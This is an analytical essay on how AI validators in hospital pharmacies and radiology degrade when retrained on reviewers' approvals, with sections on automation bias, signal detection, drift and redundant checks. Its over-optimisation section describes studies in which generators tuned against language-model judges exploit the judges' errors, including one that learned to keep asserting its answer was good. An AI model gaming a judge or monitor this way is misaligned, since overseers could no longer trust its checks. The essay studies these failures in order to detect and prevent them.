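Without retraining, the loss would stop there. But the pharmacist now sees 20 more harmful orders without a flag and approves nearly all of them. A validator trained on these approvals will give similar orders lower scores. If the pharmacist also keeps dismissing some of the remaining correct flags, the hospital may raise the threshold again.

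### What changes when the assumptions fail

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the next validator reproduces every label. Random dismissals do as little damage as evenly spread misses, because a well-trained validator with a sensible threshold still flags all such orders. To produce the decline in the table, her dismissals must follow a pattern that the validator can learn, such as always dismissing warnings about one pair of drugs. The decline could also occur if the hospital set the threshold so that the validator flagged only as many orders as reviewers rejected. In that case, the validator may still rank orders well, and lowering the threshold would recover much of the loss.

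The model also leaves out harmless orders, although retraining teaches a validator to drop false alarms as well as correct flags. If the pharmacist upholds 30% of wrong flags and never rejects a harmless order that wasn't flagged, a false alarm rate of 5% falls to 1.5% after one round and below 0.5% after two. Some of the fall in the catch rate may therefore be a trade-off for fewer false alarms. Comparing catch rates at equal false alarm rates would show whether it is.

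Reviewers' habits also change. If too many warnings tire them so much that they uphold only 80% of correct flags, the level in the top row drops from 17% to 9%. If they upheld every correct flag and still found 2% of the missed errors, the catch rate would rise slowly to about 75% after ten rounds. Reviewers who notice that the validator is getting worse may start checking unflagged orders again, which would raise *h* and slow the decline.

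The model assumes that each validator learns only from the latest round. Keeping old data would slow the decline. If the hospital kept the original record and added the same amount of new data each time, the catch rate in the top row would be 61% after five rounds and 58% after ten. It would still fall toward 17%, but very slowly. Correcting some labels would also help. If outcomes or audits gave a random 5% of harmful orders the right label regardless of the reviewer's decision, the catch rate would settle at 42%.

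Finally, the model holds the generator fixed, whereas a generator tuned to get past the validator could produce new kinds of error.

### How far reviewers follow a machine

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists defer to AI when reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, which let them choose when it was wrong. They made the first 10 AI ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 incorrect.

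| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice, and the good advice may have raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. Even so, wrong suggestions clearly pulled many of them away from the right answer.

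If the right-hand column showed a hospital's unaided catch rates and reviewers upheld 90% of correct flags, the validator's catch rate would tend toward 66% with the inexperienced readers and 82% with the very experienced ones. The comparison is rough, because choosing a category on a scale is a different task from stopping a harmful order. But it suggests that deference this strong would not cause a steep decline by itself. For the unaided catch rate to drop to 2%, reviewers would have to almost stop examining unflagged cases. That could happen in a busy pharmacy, but not in an experiment that asks people to rate every image.

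Physicians also make more mistakes when a language model gives them flawed advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group got sound suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to Patel's newsletter AI-Rx. Beger reports in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* that accuracy was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and that the physicians' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

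The drop is much smaller than in the mammography experiment. One reason may be that half of the second group's cases had no planted error, and about 30% of participants did not consult the chatbot. Still, the trial shows that a course on AI's weaknesses isn't enough to stop physicians from following bad advice they were free to ignore.

People can also accept false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition,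 so the lack of effect among the most experienced needs confirmation. A hospital that retrained its validator on verdicts like those of the inexperienced readers would teach it to repeat the false alarms.

Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its bad advice either. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice despite such a warning. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

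Reviewers sometimes agree with an AI without looking at the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they had changed the rating, they gave a mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. As with the pharmacist's four approvals, the record would not show whether someone had looked again or simply trusted the AI.

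Researchers know less about how often people dismiss correct flags. The radiology societies' statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because it came from an algorithm. People often override medication alerts, but many of those overrides are justified, so the override rates are a poor measure of *u*.

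The effort of disagreeing can instead make a reviewer more likely to uphold an AI's flags. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To override the flag, she must document her reasons and accept liability if she is wrong. This would make her more likely to uphold both correct flags and false alarms, but it would not make her look harder at a nodule the tool had passed.

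### Simulations with hospital data

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a feedback loop in intensive care. A model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and clinicians believe it, they may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient then dies, and the hospital's record appears to confirm the prediction.

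The team used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's label to "died". They repeatedly retrained the model on the altered data, each time resetting its threshold to target a 20% false alarm rate. When clinicians trusted every prediction, the true false alarm rate still kept rising, because the researchers set the threshold partly using labels already corrupted by the model's errors.

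The AUC, a common performance measure, did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, whatever the threshold. In a run with a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed steady while false alarms climbed, because the model still ranked patients well but the threshold was in the wrong place. Random forests, which can fit more complicated patterns, fared worse. With feedback, an updated forest performed less well than one the researchers had trained once and never updated.

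False alarms grew in this simulation, whereas the pharmacy's validator came to miss more errors. In the intensive-care scenario, a patient who would have died despite treatment dies whatever the model predicts, so the model's misses always show up in the data. In the pharmacy, a missed error may go unnoticed. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), states that the same results would hold symmetrically if misses corrupted the labels, but its experiments cover only false alarms.

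The later paper also supports the distinction between random and patterned mistakes. The team compared two ways of letting about the same number of errors into the labels. In one, the model started with a false alarm rate of 20% and people corrected half of its false alarms at random. In the other, a higher threshold gave the model a false alarm rate of 10%, and people corrected nothing. The first model deteriorated much less. Random corrections gave it some correct labels for every kind of false alarm, whereas the second model got no corrections for the false alarms it was most confident about.

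More flexible models deteriorated faster when the false alarm rate was high, because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely. Keeping old training data slowed the decline, as in the simple model. In the 2020 simulation, retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst options, although earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it as a way to adapt quickly to a new record system. In the 2022 experiments, frequent updates did more damage than occasional ones if the team discarded old data, but not significantly more if the team kept it.

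Adam and colleagues then tried to find and remove the corrupted labels automatically. On a set of credit records, none of their methods did better than chance. They also note that a silent trial, which hospitals often run before putting a model into use, cannot reveal the loop. Clinicians don't see the model's predictions during such a trial, so the predictions cannot influence the labels.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, studied how a model's correct predictions can make later versions less accurate. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors respond with treatment that saves him. His record now shows signs of danger followed by survival, so the next model learns to underestimate those signs. The team simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston.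 They held the catch rate at 90%, so any decline in performance appeared as extra false alarms. After one retraining, a model for predicting death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged.

An earlier preprint of the research, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that even when only 5% of the model's correct warnings led to a patient's rescue, its false alarm rate rose from 56% to 73% after one retraining. The loss levelled off after one or two rounds. Part of it may be due to another of the researchers' assumptions, that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe would die through neglect. These deaths occur among people who look healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more healthy-looking patients.

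This differs from validator capture because the labels are outcomes rather than approvals, but it shows that a hospital cannot protect a validator just by retraining it on raw outcomes. If the validator flags an overdose and the pharmacist stops it, the patient is unharmed, and a careless analyst might label the order as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the same problem in theory. Once people act on a risk score, the score affects the outcome, and a replacement built without accounting for that effect will misestimate the risks.

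Never retraining is also a poor answer, because patients and practices change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The researchers ran the model on past records, so its predictions could not have influenced who was admitted. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the effect of retraining a validator whose verdicts people see.

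### The radiology scenario

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop could develop in radiology. Junior radiologists train on images annotated by AI, so they learn to spot what it marks. Senior radiologists work without the AI less often, lose some of their skill, and catch fewer of the errors it misses. Physicians confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Over time, independent judgement weakens and the range of diagnoses narrows.

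The scenario is an invented example in the paper's introduction, supporting a broader argument that AI systems change the environments they enter. In it, the unaided catch rate falls as people use the system, which the simple model leaves out. If that rate fell from 30% to 20%, the level the validator tends toward would drop only from 75% to 67%. A further fall from 10% to 2% would take that level from 50% to 17%. A department could therefore lose a good deal of skill before its validator got much worse, and then see the validator decline steeply.

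Beger calls the full loop a projection but argues that the trial in Pakistan demonstrates the link that drives it. This overstates the trial, which tested how physicians responded to flawed advice on six cases. It did not follow them through months of use, so it cannot show whether their unaided skill declined, and no one retrained a model on their answers.

### Evidence from systems in use

According to *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018), researchers had noted feedback loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Researchers have since simulated such loops in detail. No published study appears to have followed a medical checking layer through several rounds of retraining on its own reviewers' approvals. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis from outside medicine, which found that Zillow's house-price model had amplified pricing errors,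 particularly when it overestimated.

Medical models get worse in use, but causes other than their own influence can explain the decline. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that tracked four models across 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their performance gradually declined, and the researchers attributed this to changes in the patients. The article's evidence that a model's own influence can erode its accuracy comes from the simulation by Vaid and colleagues.

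Deference may also be weaker in some clinics than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often the physicians would have noticed a mistake by the chatbot, because the comparison didn't single out cases where the chatbot was wrong.

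The lack of direct evidence for the full loop is only weak evidence that it is rare. Retraining has received little academic study in medicine, as *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* points out. Hospitals would also find the loop hard to detect with ordinary monitoring. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues examine one apparent solution, monitoring a model only on patients whom nobody treated in response to its predictions. Those patients are mostly ones the model rated low-risk, and the mix changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. A hospital could then see measured performance change only because clinicians were behaving differently. To distinguish this from a change in the model, it would need to know which predictions people had acted on, and Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to start recording this.

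## How capture differs from other ways a check fails

Suppose a hospital carefully reviews its approved orders and finds that its validator's catch rate has fallen from 70% to 35%. Retraining on approvals could have caused this, but so could a raised threshold, a new drug, or a generator that someone has tuned to get its orders approved. The hospital needs to know which of these it was, because the remedy for one problem can make another worse.

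### A lenient validator and a blunted one

A trained validator usually scores harmful orders higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so any threshold misses some harmful orders and flags some harmless ones. A validator can start missing more harmful orders because someone raised the threshold, or because its scores no longer separate the two groups as well.

Signal detection theory, a body of work on how people and machines pick out faint signals, measures these changes separately. Discrimination, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless orders, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas.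 For a validator they become:

*d'* = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64. A *d'* of 0 means the validator flags harmful and harmless orders equally often. A higher *c* means it needs stronger grounds to flag an order and is therefore more lenient.

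The table shows the formulas' results for the original validator and for two later versions that each catch 35% of harmful orders. As before, 200 of the 10,000 orders are assumed to be harmful.

| Validator | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d'* | *c* | Harmful orders missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 60 | 490 |
| Lenient version | 35% | 0.5% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 130 | 49 |
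| Blunted version | 35% | 5% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 130 | 490 |

The lenient version can still tell good orders from bad ones. If the hospital lowers its threshold until it catches 70% again, the false alarm rate returns to about 5%. No threshold restores the blunted version's earlier performance. Lowering its threshold enough to catch 70% would raise the false alarm rate to 23%, or nearly 2,300 pointless warnings a month.

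Overall accuracy is misleading here too. The lenient version gives the right verdict on 98.2% of orders and the original on only 94.5%.

Capture means that a checker catches less at the same false alarm rate, so the lenient version is not captured, even if approvals caused its leniency. The hospital that raised its threshold because the pharmacist had dismissed correct flags let more harm through, but it could restore the earlier performance by lowering that one setting. The blunted version may be captured, but a low *d'* is not enough to show this, because other causes can also lower it.

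### Where the two measures mislead

The formulas assume that the scores of harmful and harmless orders follow bell curves with the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes what to use when the spreads differ. Suppose the harmful orders' scores vary one and a half times as much as the harmless ones'. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.5% would then cut the catch rate from 70% to 46%. The calculated *d'* would rise from 2.2 to 2.5, so the validator would seem to have improved even though only its threshold had changed. The AUC avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. However, calculating it requires the scores themselves or several levels of confidence, whereas *d'* needs only the verdicts.

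A single *d'* can also hide a loss that affects one kind of order. Of the 200 harmful orders in the earlier example, 150 had unusual doses and 50 were for patients whose kidneys had recently got worse. Suppose the validator used to catch 70% of each kind and now catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second, with false alarms steady at 5% in both groups. It still catches 140 of the 200, so its overall *d'* remains 2.2, but for the kidney patients *d'* has fallen from 2.2 to 0.4. Capture is likely to look like this because it comes from patterns in what reviewers miss, so a hospital should calculate *d'* separately for each kind of error it worries about.

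Small samples limit how precisely anyone can separate a shift in the criterion, *c*, from a change in sensitivity, *d'*. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model assesses damaged buildings, counts a change as a pure criterion shift if *c* moves by more than 0.10 and *d'* by no more than 0.10. With 200 harmful orders, the standard error of *d'* is about 0.10, so the hospital would need a wider tolerance or many more known errors.

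### What changes a language model's criterion

The wording of a judge model's instructions works much like a classifier's threshold. It mostly changes the criterion, which measures bias towards one answer, rather than *d'*, which measures how well the model tells the cases apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared families of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, across 13 models. The choice of family explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the equivalent variation in *d'*. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern when it changed things that should affect only the criterion. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the rates had room to change, and *d'* did so in three.

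Rewording a judge's instructions to match past approvals probably increases its leniency more than it reduces its ability to tell good outputs from bad, and developers can probably reverse the damage by rewording the instructions again. Better instructions are unlikely to fix a judge that lacks that ability. This is consistent with Ghafouri's clinical judges, which benefited far more from seeing the agent's actions than from a safety checklist.

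The criterion can also move towards suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models were always given a customer review that exposed the error. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked each recommendation, and in one condition left it out. When the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they described, the most elaborate account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, compared with no account. The reported *d'*, a measure of discrimination, did not fall. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had become more suspicious, not less able. They recommend recalibration for a bad criterion and a more capable model for poor discrimination.

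Their evidence on discrimination is weaker than it looks. The models caught 99% to 100% of the errors, and a catch rate of exactly 100% makes *d'* infinite, so the reported figures depend on a statistical correction. Harder errors would give a better test. A more capable model would not fix capture, because it would learn the reviewers' mistakes from the same approvals, perhaps more exactly.

### Ordinary drift

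Drift happens when the cases change but the validator stays the same. For example, a hospital might start using a new blood thinner when the validator's training data contains no overdoses of it. Even if every training label was correct when written, *d'* would still fall on this month's orders.

Testing the validator on a stored set of old orders with outcome labels helps to distinguish drift from capture. If drift is the only problem, the validator will perform as well on those orders as it ever did, but if retraining has captured it, it will do worse than the version it replaced. If the hospital trained its validator on approvals from the start, there is no better earlier version, so the hospital has to compare the validator with a model trained on outcomes.

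Mistaking capture for drift does the most harm when the hospital applies the usual remedy for drift, which is to retrain the validator on recent cases. If the recent labels are approvals from reviewers who defer to the validator, retraining will teach the validator about the new drug but also teach it to approve the errors those reviewers missed.

### Over-optimisation

Capture is a change in the validator, and it can happen even if the generator stays the same. In over-optimisation, by contrast, developers tune a generator to score well with a judge, and the generator's outputs shift towards whatever the judge overrates. This can happen even if the judge never changes.

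The standard experiment dates from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large model stand in for people, because human labels are expensive. Its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller judges on its preferences and then optimised a generator's answers against those judges. In the simpler method, best-of-*n*, the generator writes *n* answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The true score followed this curve:

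true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* (unrelated to *d'*) measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the generator's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the judge. The true score rises at first, peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and falls below its starting point once *d* passes *α*/*β*, while the smaller judge's own score keeps rising. Training the generator by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts it towards answers that score well, produced a similar rise and fall in the true score.

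Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge learns to favour length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. This resembles drift, since the cases change in both. But drift happens regardless of what the validator misses, as when a new drug reaches the market, while tuning selects the cases that the judge gets wrong.

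More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a rule for how far optimisation can safely go. The safe distance, measured as KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would only about double it. The experiments used a large model in place of people and selected among a fixed generator's answers without retraining the generator.

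Experiments published in 2026 show a worse pattern, in which the true score hardly rises. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When the training instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the inflation in the judge's pass rate disappeared.

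Zhou's results also show that *d'* can fall without any change to the judge. A larger model that played no part in the training graded answers from before and after it. The model rejected 43% of the wrong answers from before training but only 23% of those from after, while its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 7%. Those figures imply that *d'* fell from about 1.4 to 0.8, entirely because the answers changed.

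The problem was severe because Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length, which left many wrong answers that the judge could approve. When the generator could reason at length, it solved 84% of a related set of problems before training, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against frozen judges in 12 pairings and found no clear gain in accuracy. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted answer got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end.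 Wang distinguishes this from over-optimisation in Gao's sense because the true score did not first improve. The models learned to exploit errors that the judges had made from the start.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment outside arithmetic in which a small judge soon gave a generator much higher scores, while a stronger judge's scores showed only limited improvement. In another experiment, a generator learned to state repeatedly that its own answer was good.

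To counter over-optimisation, developers can stop tuning earlier, or regularly collect fresh human labels on the generator's new outputs and train a new judge on them. Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%, but it works only when the judge can solve the problem itself. Fresh labels contribute to capture if the people supplying them see the judge's verdict first and go along with it.

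### Tampering and conflicts of interest

Someone may also tamper with the approval record, adding or altering entries so that the next validator lets a particular kind of output through. The false labels then come from an outsider or a dishonest insider, whereas in capture they come from people doing their ordinary work. Overall *d'* might barely change, since a tamperer usually wants the validator to miss only one kind of output. The hospital can restrict who edits the record, log every change, and restore an earlier copy. Restoring a copy does not help against capture, because the pharmacist's false approvals were wrong when first recorded.

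In regulatory capture, by contrast, the regulator may see a fault clearly and still have reasons to let it pass. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar worry about letting AI developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

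The Futurium essay does not distinguish between the two kinds of capture. It applies the term "regulatory capture" to AI companies whose models also power the tools for overseeing AI, and compares them with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the firms they rated. It then describes a monitor that learns the wrong behavior from its training signal. Both problems could occur in the same company, but they would need separate fixes, a change in who pays for the monitor and better labels for training it. Self-interest can still contribute to validator capture, for example if managers choose approvals as labels because outcomes would be slower and more embarrassing to collect.

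### Three hard cases

A validator that approves 99% of orders because the generator has become very good has not been captured. Suppose one hospital's validator catches 70% of harmful orders with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and the generator has cut its harmful orders from 200 in 10,000 to 20. The validator flags 14 harmful orders and about 50 harmless ones, and approves 99.4%. At another hospital, the generator still makes 200 harmful orders, and a much worse validator catches 10 of them, raises 49 false alarms, and also approves 99.4%. Six harmful orders get past the first validator and 190 get past the second, so you can't tell from the approval rate which hospital has a problem.

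The false alarm rate limits how high the approval rate can go. A validator that flags 5% of harmless orders cannot approve 99% of all orders, however good the generator becomes. If its approval rate climbs that high, its threshold, its training or the harmless orders themselves must have changed.

The case is less clear if the generator has stopped making easy mistakes but still makes a few hard ones. The remaining mistakes are the hardest for the validator to catch, so its catch rate drops even though nobody has changed it. This is drift, or over-optimisation if developers tuned the generator against this validator.

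**A hospital switches off a fixed rule because staff kept overriding it.** This is capture if outcomes would have justified keeping the rule. Imagine two rules that each fire 300 times a month. The first warns about a familiar pair of drugs and is right 30 times, but doctors nearly always override it. The second is right only 6 times, but doctors usually accept it because the suggested change takes one click. A hospital that goes by overrides keeps the second rule, with 6 catches and 294 false alarms. A hospital that goes by outcomes keeps the first, with 30 catches and 270 false alarms. Going by overrides therefore means 24 fewer catches and 24 more false alarms a month, which is a loss of discrimination and not just leniency. If the doctors had been right to ignore the first rule, switching it off would have been sensible maintenance. Either way, the decision is unusually easy to reverse,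 because the rule is written down and the hospital can turn it back on.

**A hospital never retrains its validator, but its reviewers have stopped reading the warnings.** The validator isn't captured, because it still flags the same 140 harmful orders with the same *d'*. But if the reviewers click through every warning, all 200 harmful orders reach the wards. Futurium's radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift is in much the same position. The reviewing has failed, probably because of workload and too much trust in the machine. Retraining the validator, even on perfect labels, would not get reviewers to read its warnings.

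The danger is that the hospital could use these reviewers' decisions to train a validator. The record contains 10,000 approvals and no rejections, so a single round of retraining on it would capture the validator by teaching it to approve everything.

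## Why a second check of the same kind adds less than it seems to

A hospital that doubts its validator might buy a second one and block any order that either of them flags. If each misses 30% of harmful orders, both will usually miss more than 9% of them, or 18 of the month's 200, because an order that gets past one validator is often hard for the other as well. The 9% figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the second validator is no more likely than usual to miss an order that the first has missed.

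### When some errors are harder than others

Engineers ran into this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among their programs decides each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the argument also applies to checks that miss errors.

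Imagine all the validators that different teams might build by the same method from the same kind of data. For any particular error, let *θ* be the share of those validators that would miss it. If a hospital picks two of them at random, the chance that both miss that error is *θ*². Averaging over all errors gives:

chance that both miss = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the figure multiplication gives. The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. The variance cannot be negative, so two similar checks do no better on average than the multiplied figure, and they match it only if every error is equally hard to catch.

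Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. In one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25% because they face the same conditions, even though neither coin affects the other.

With validators the gap can be much larger. Suppose the hardest fifth of harmful orders, 40 of the 200, get past every validator of a certain kind, and each validator misses only 12.5% of the remaining 160. Each then misses 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, on average. The variance is 0.1225, so two such validators both miss 0.09 + 0.1225, or 21%. That is about 42 orders, more than twice the 18 the hospital expected. The first validator alone misses 60 orders, of which 40 are hard and 20 are not. The second catches most of the 20 but none of the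 40. A third would reduce the joint misses only to about 20%, and adding more could not take them below that.

Checking the 40 hard orders might require a laboratory result that none of the validators receives. They might also be orders that the hospital's pharmacist habitually approves by mistake, if every validator learned from her approvals. Buying the second validator from another company would not help if both companies trained their validators on the same record.

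Comparing the two validators' catches could falsely reassure the hospital. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Here each validator catches 140 harmful orders, and both catch about 122 of the same ones, so the method gives an estimate of 160 harmful orders in all. Together they have caught about 158, so the hospital would conclude that only two or three had got through, when the true number is 42. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, and it cannot count orders that neither validator can catch.

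### A second check with other weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both checks come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. For two checks A and B, the formula becomes:

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>

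The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and then the pair does better than two independent checks would. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory.

Suppose the hospital pairs its first validator with one that also misses 30% of harmful orders overall, but misses 12.5% of the hardest fifth and 34.4% of the rest. The chance that both miss a harmful order is 0.2 × 1 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.344, or 5.9%. The table compares this pair with the alternatives.

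| Second validator (each misses 30% on its own, or 60 of 200) | Harmful orders that both miss | Share of the first validator's 60 misses that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy that always gives the same verdict | 60 | 0% |
| Another validator built in the same way | 42 | 29% |
| An independent validator | 18 | 70% |
| A validator with the opposite weak spots | 12 | 80% |

All four have the same catch rate, so a hospital that tested them one at a time would have no reason to prefer one over another.

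Littlewood, Popov and colleagues concede that separately written programs may be unlikely to fail in such a complementary way, but they find it more plausible that methods of finding faults would. For example, testing a program and analysing its code without running it may each be strong where the other is weak. The researchers also point out that people already expect diminishing returns from repeating one method, and sensibly switch to another when the first stops finding many faults.

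A second validator also adds false alarms. If each validator independently flags 5% of harmless orders, together they flag 9.75%, or about 960 a month instead of 490. Lowering the first validator's threshold until it alone produced that many false alarms would raise its catch rate from 70% to about 81%, assuming its scores follow the bell curves described earlier. That is slightly more than the 79% that the two similar validators catch together. The pair with opposite weak spots catches 94%, and to match that, the first validator alone would have to flag about 27% of harmless orders.

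Similar validators often raise the same false alarms, so adding a second one creates less extra work. But an exact copy, which adds no false alarms, also catches no additional errors.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more. They counted a test as failed if the program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

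Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, according to the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Sharing a university did not explain this, because the common faults the researchers analysed appeared at both. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the slips that only one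 programmer makes and leave the misunderstandings that many share. If so, a validator that has passed a hospital's acceptance tests may share a larger proportion of its faults with other validators than it did before testing.

Knight and Leveson tested a single problem and claimed only that writing several versions might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

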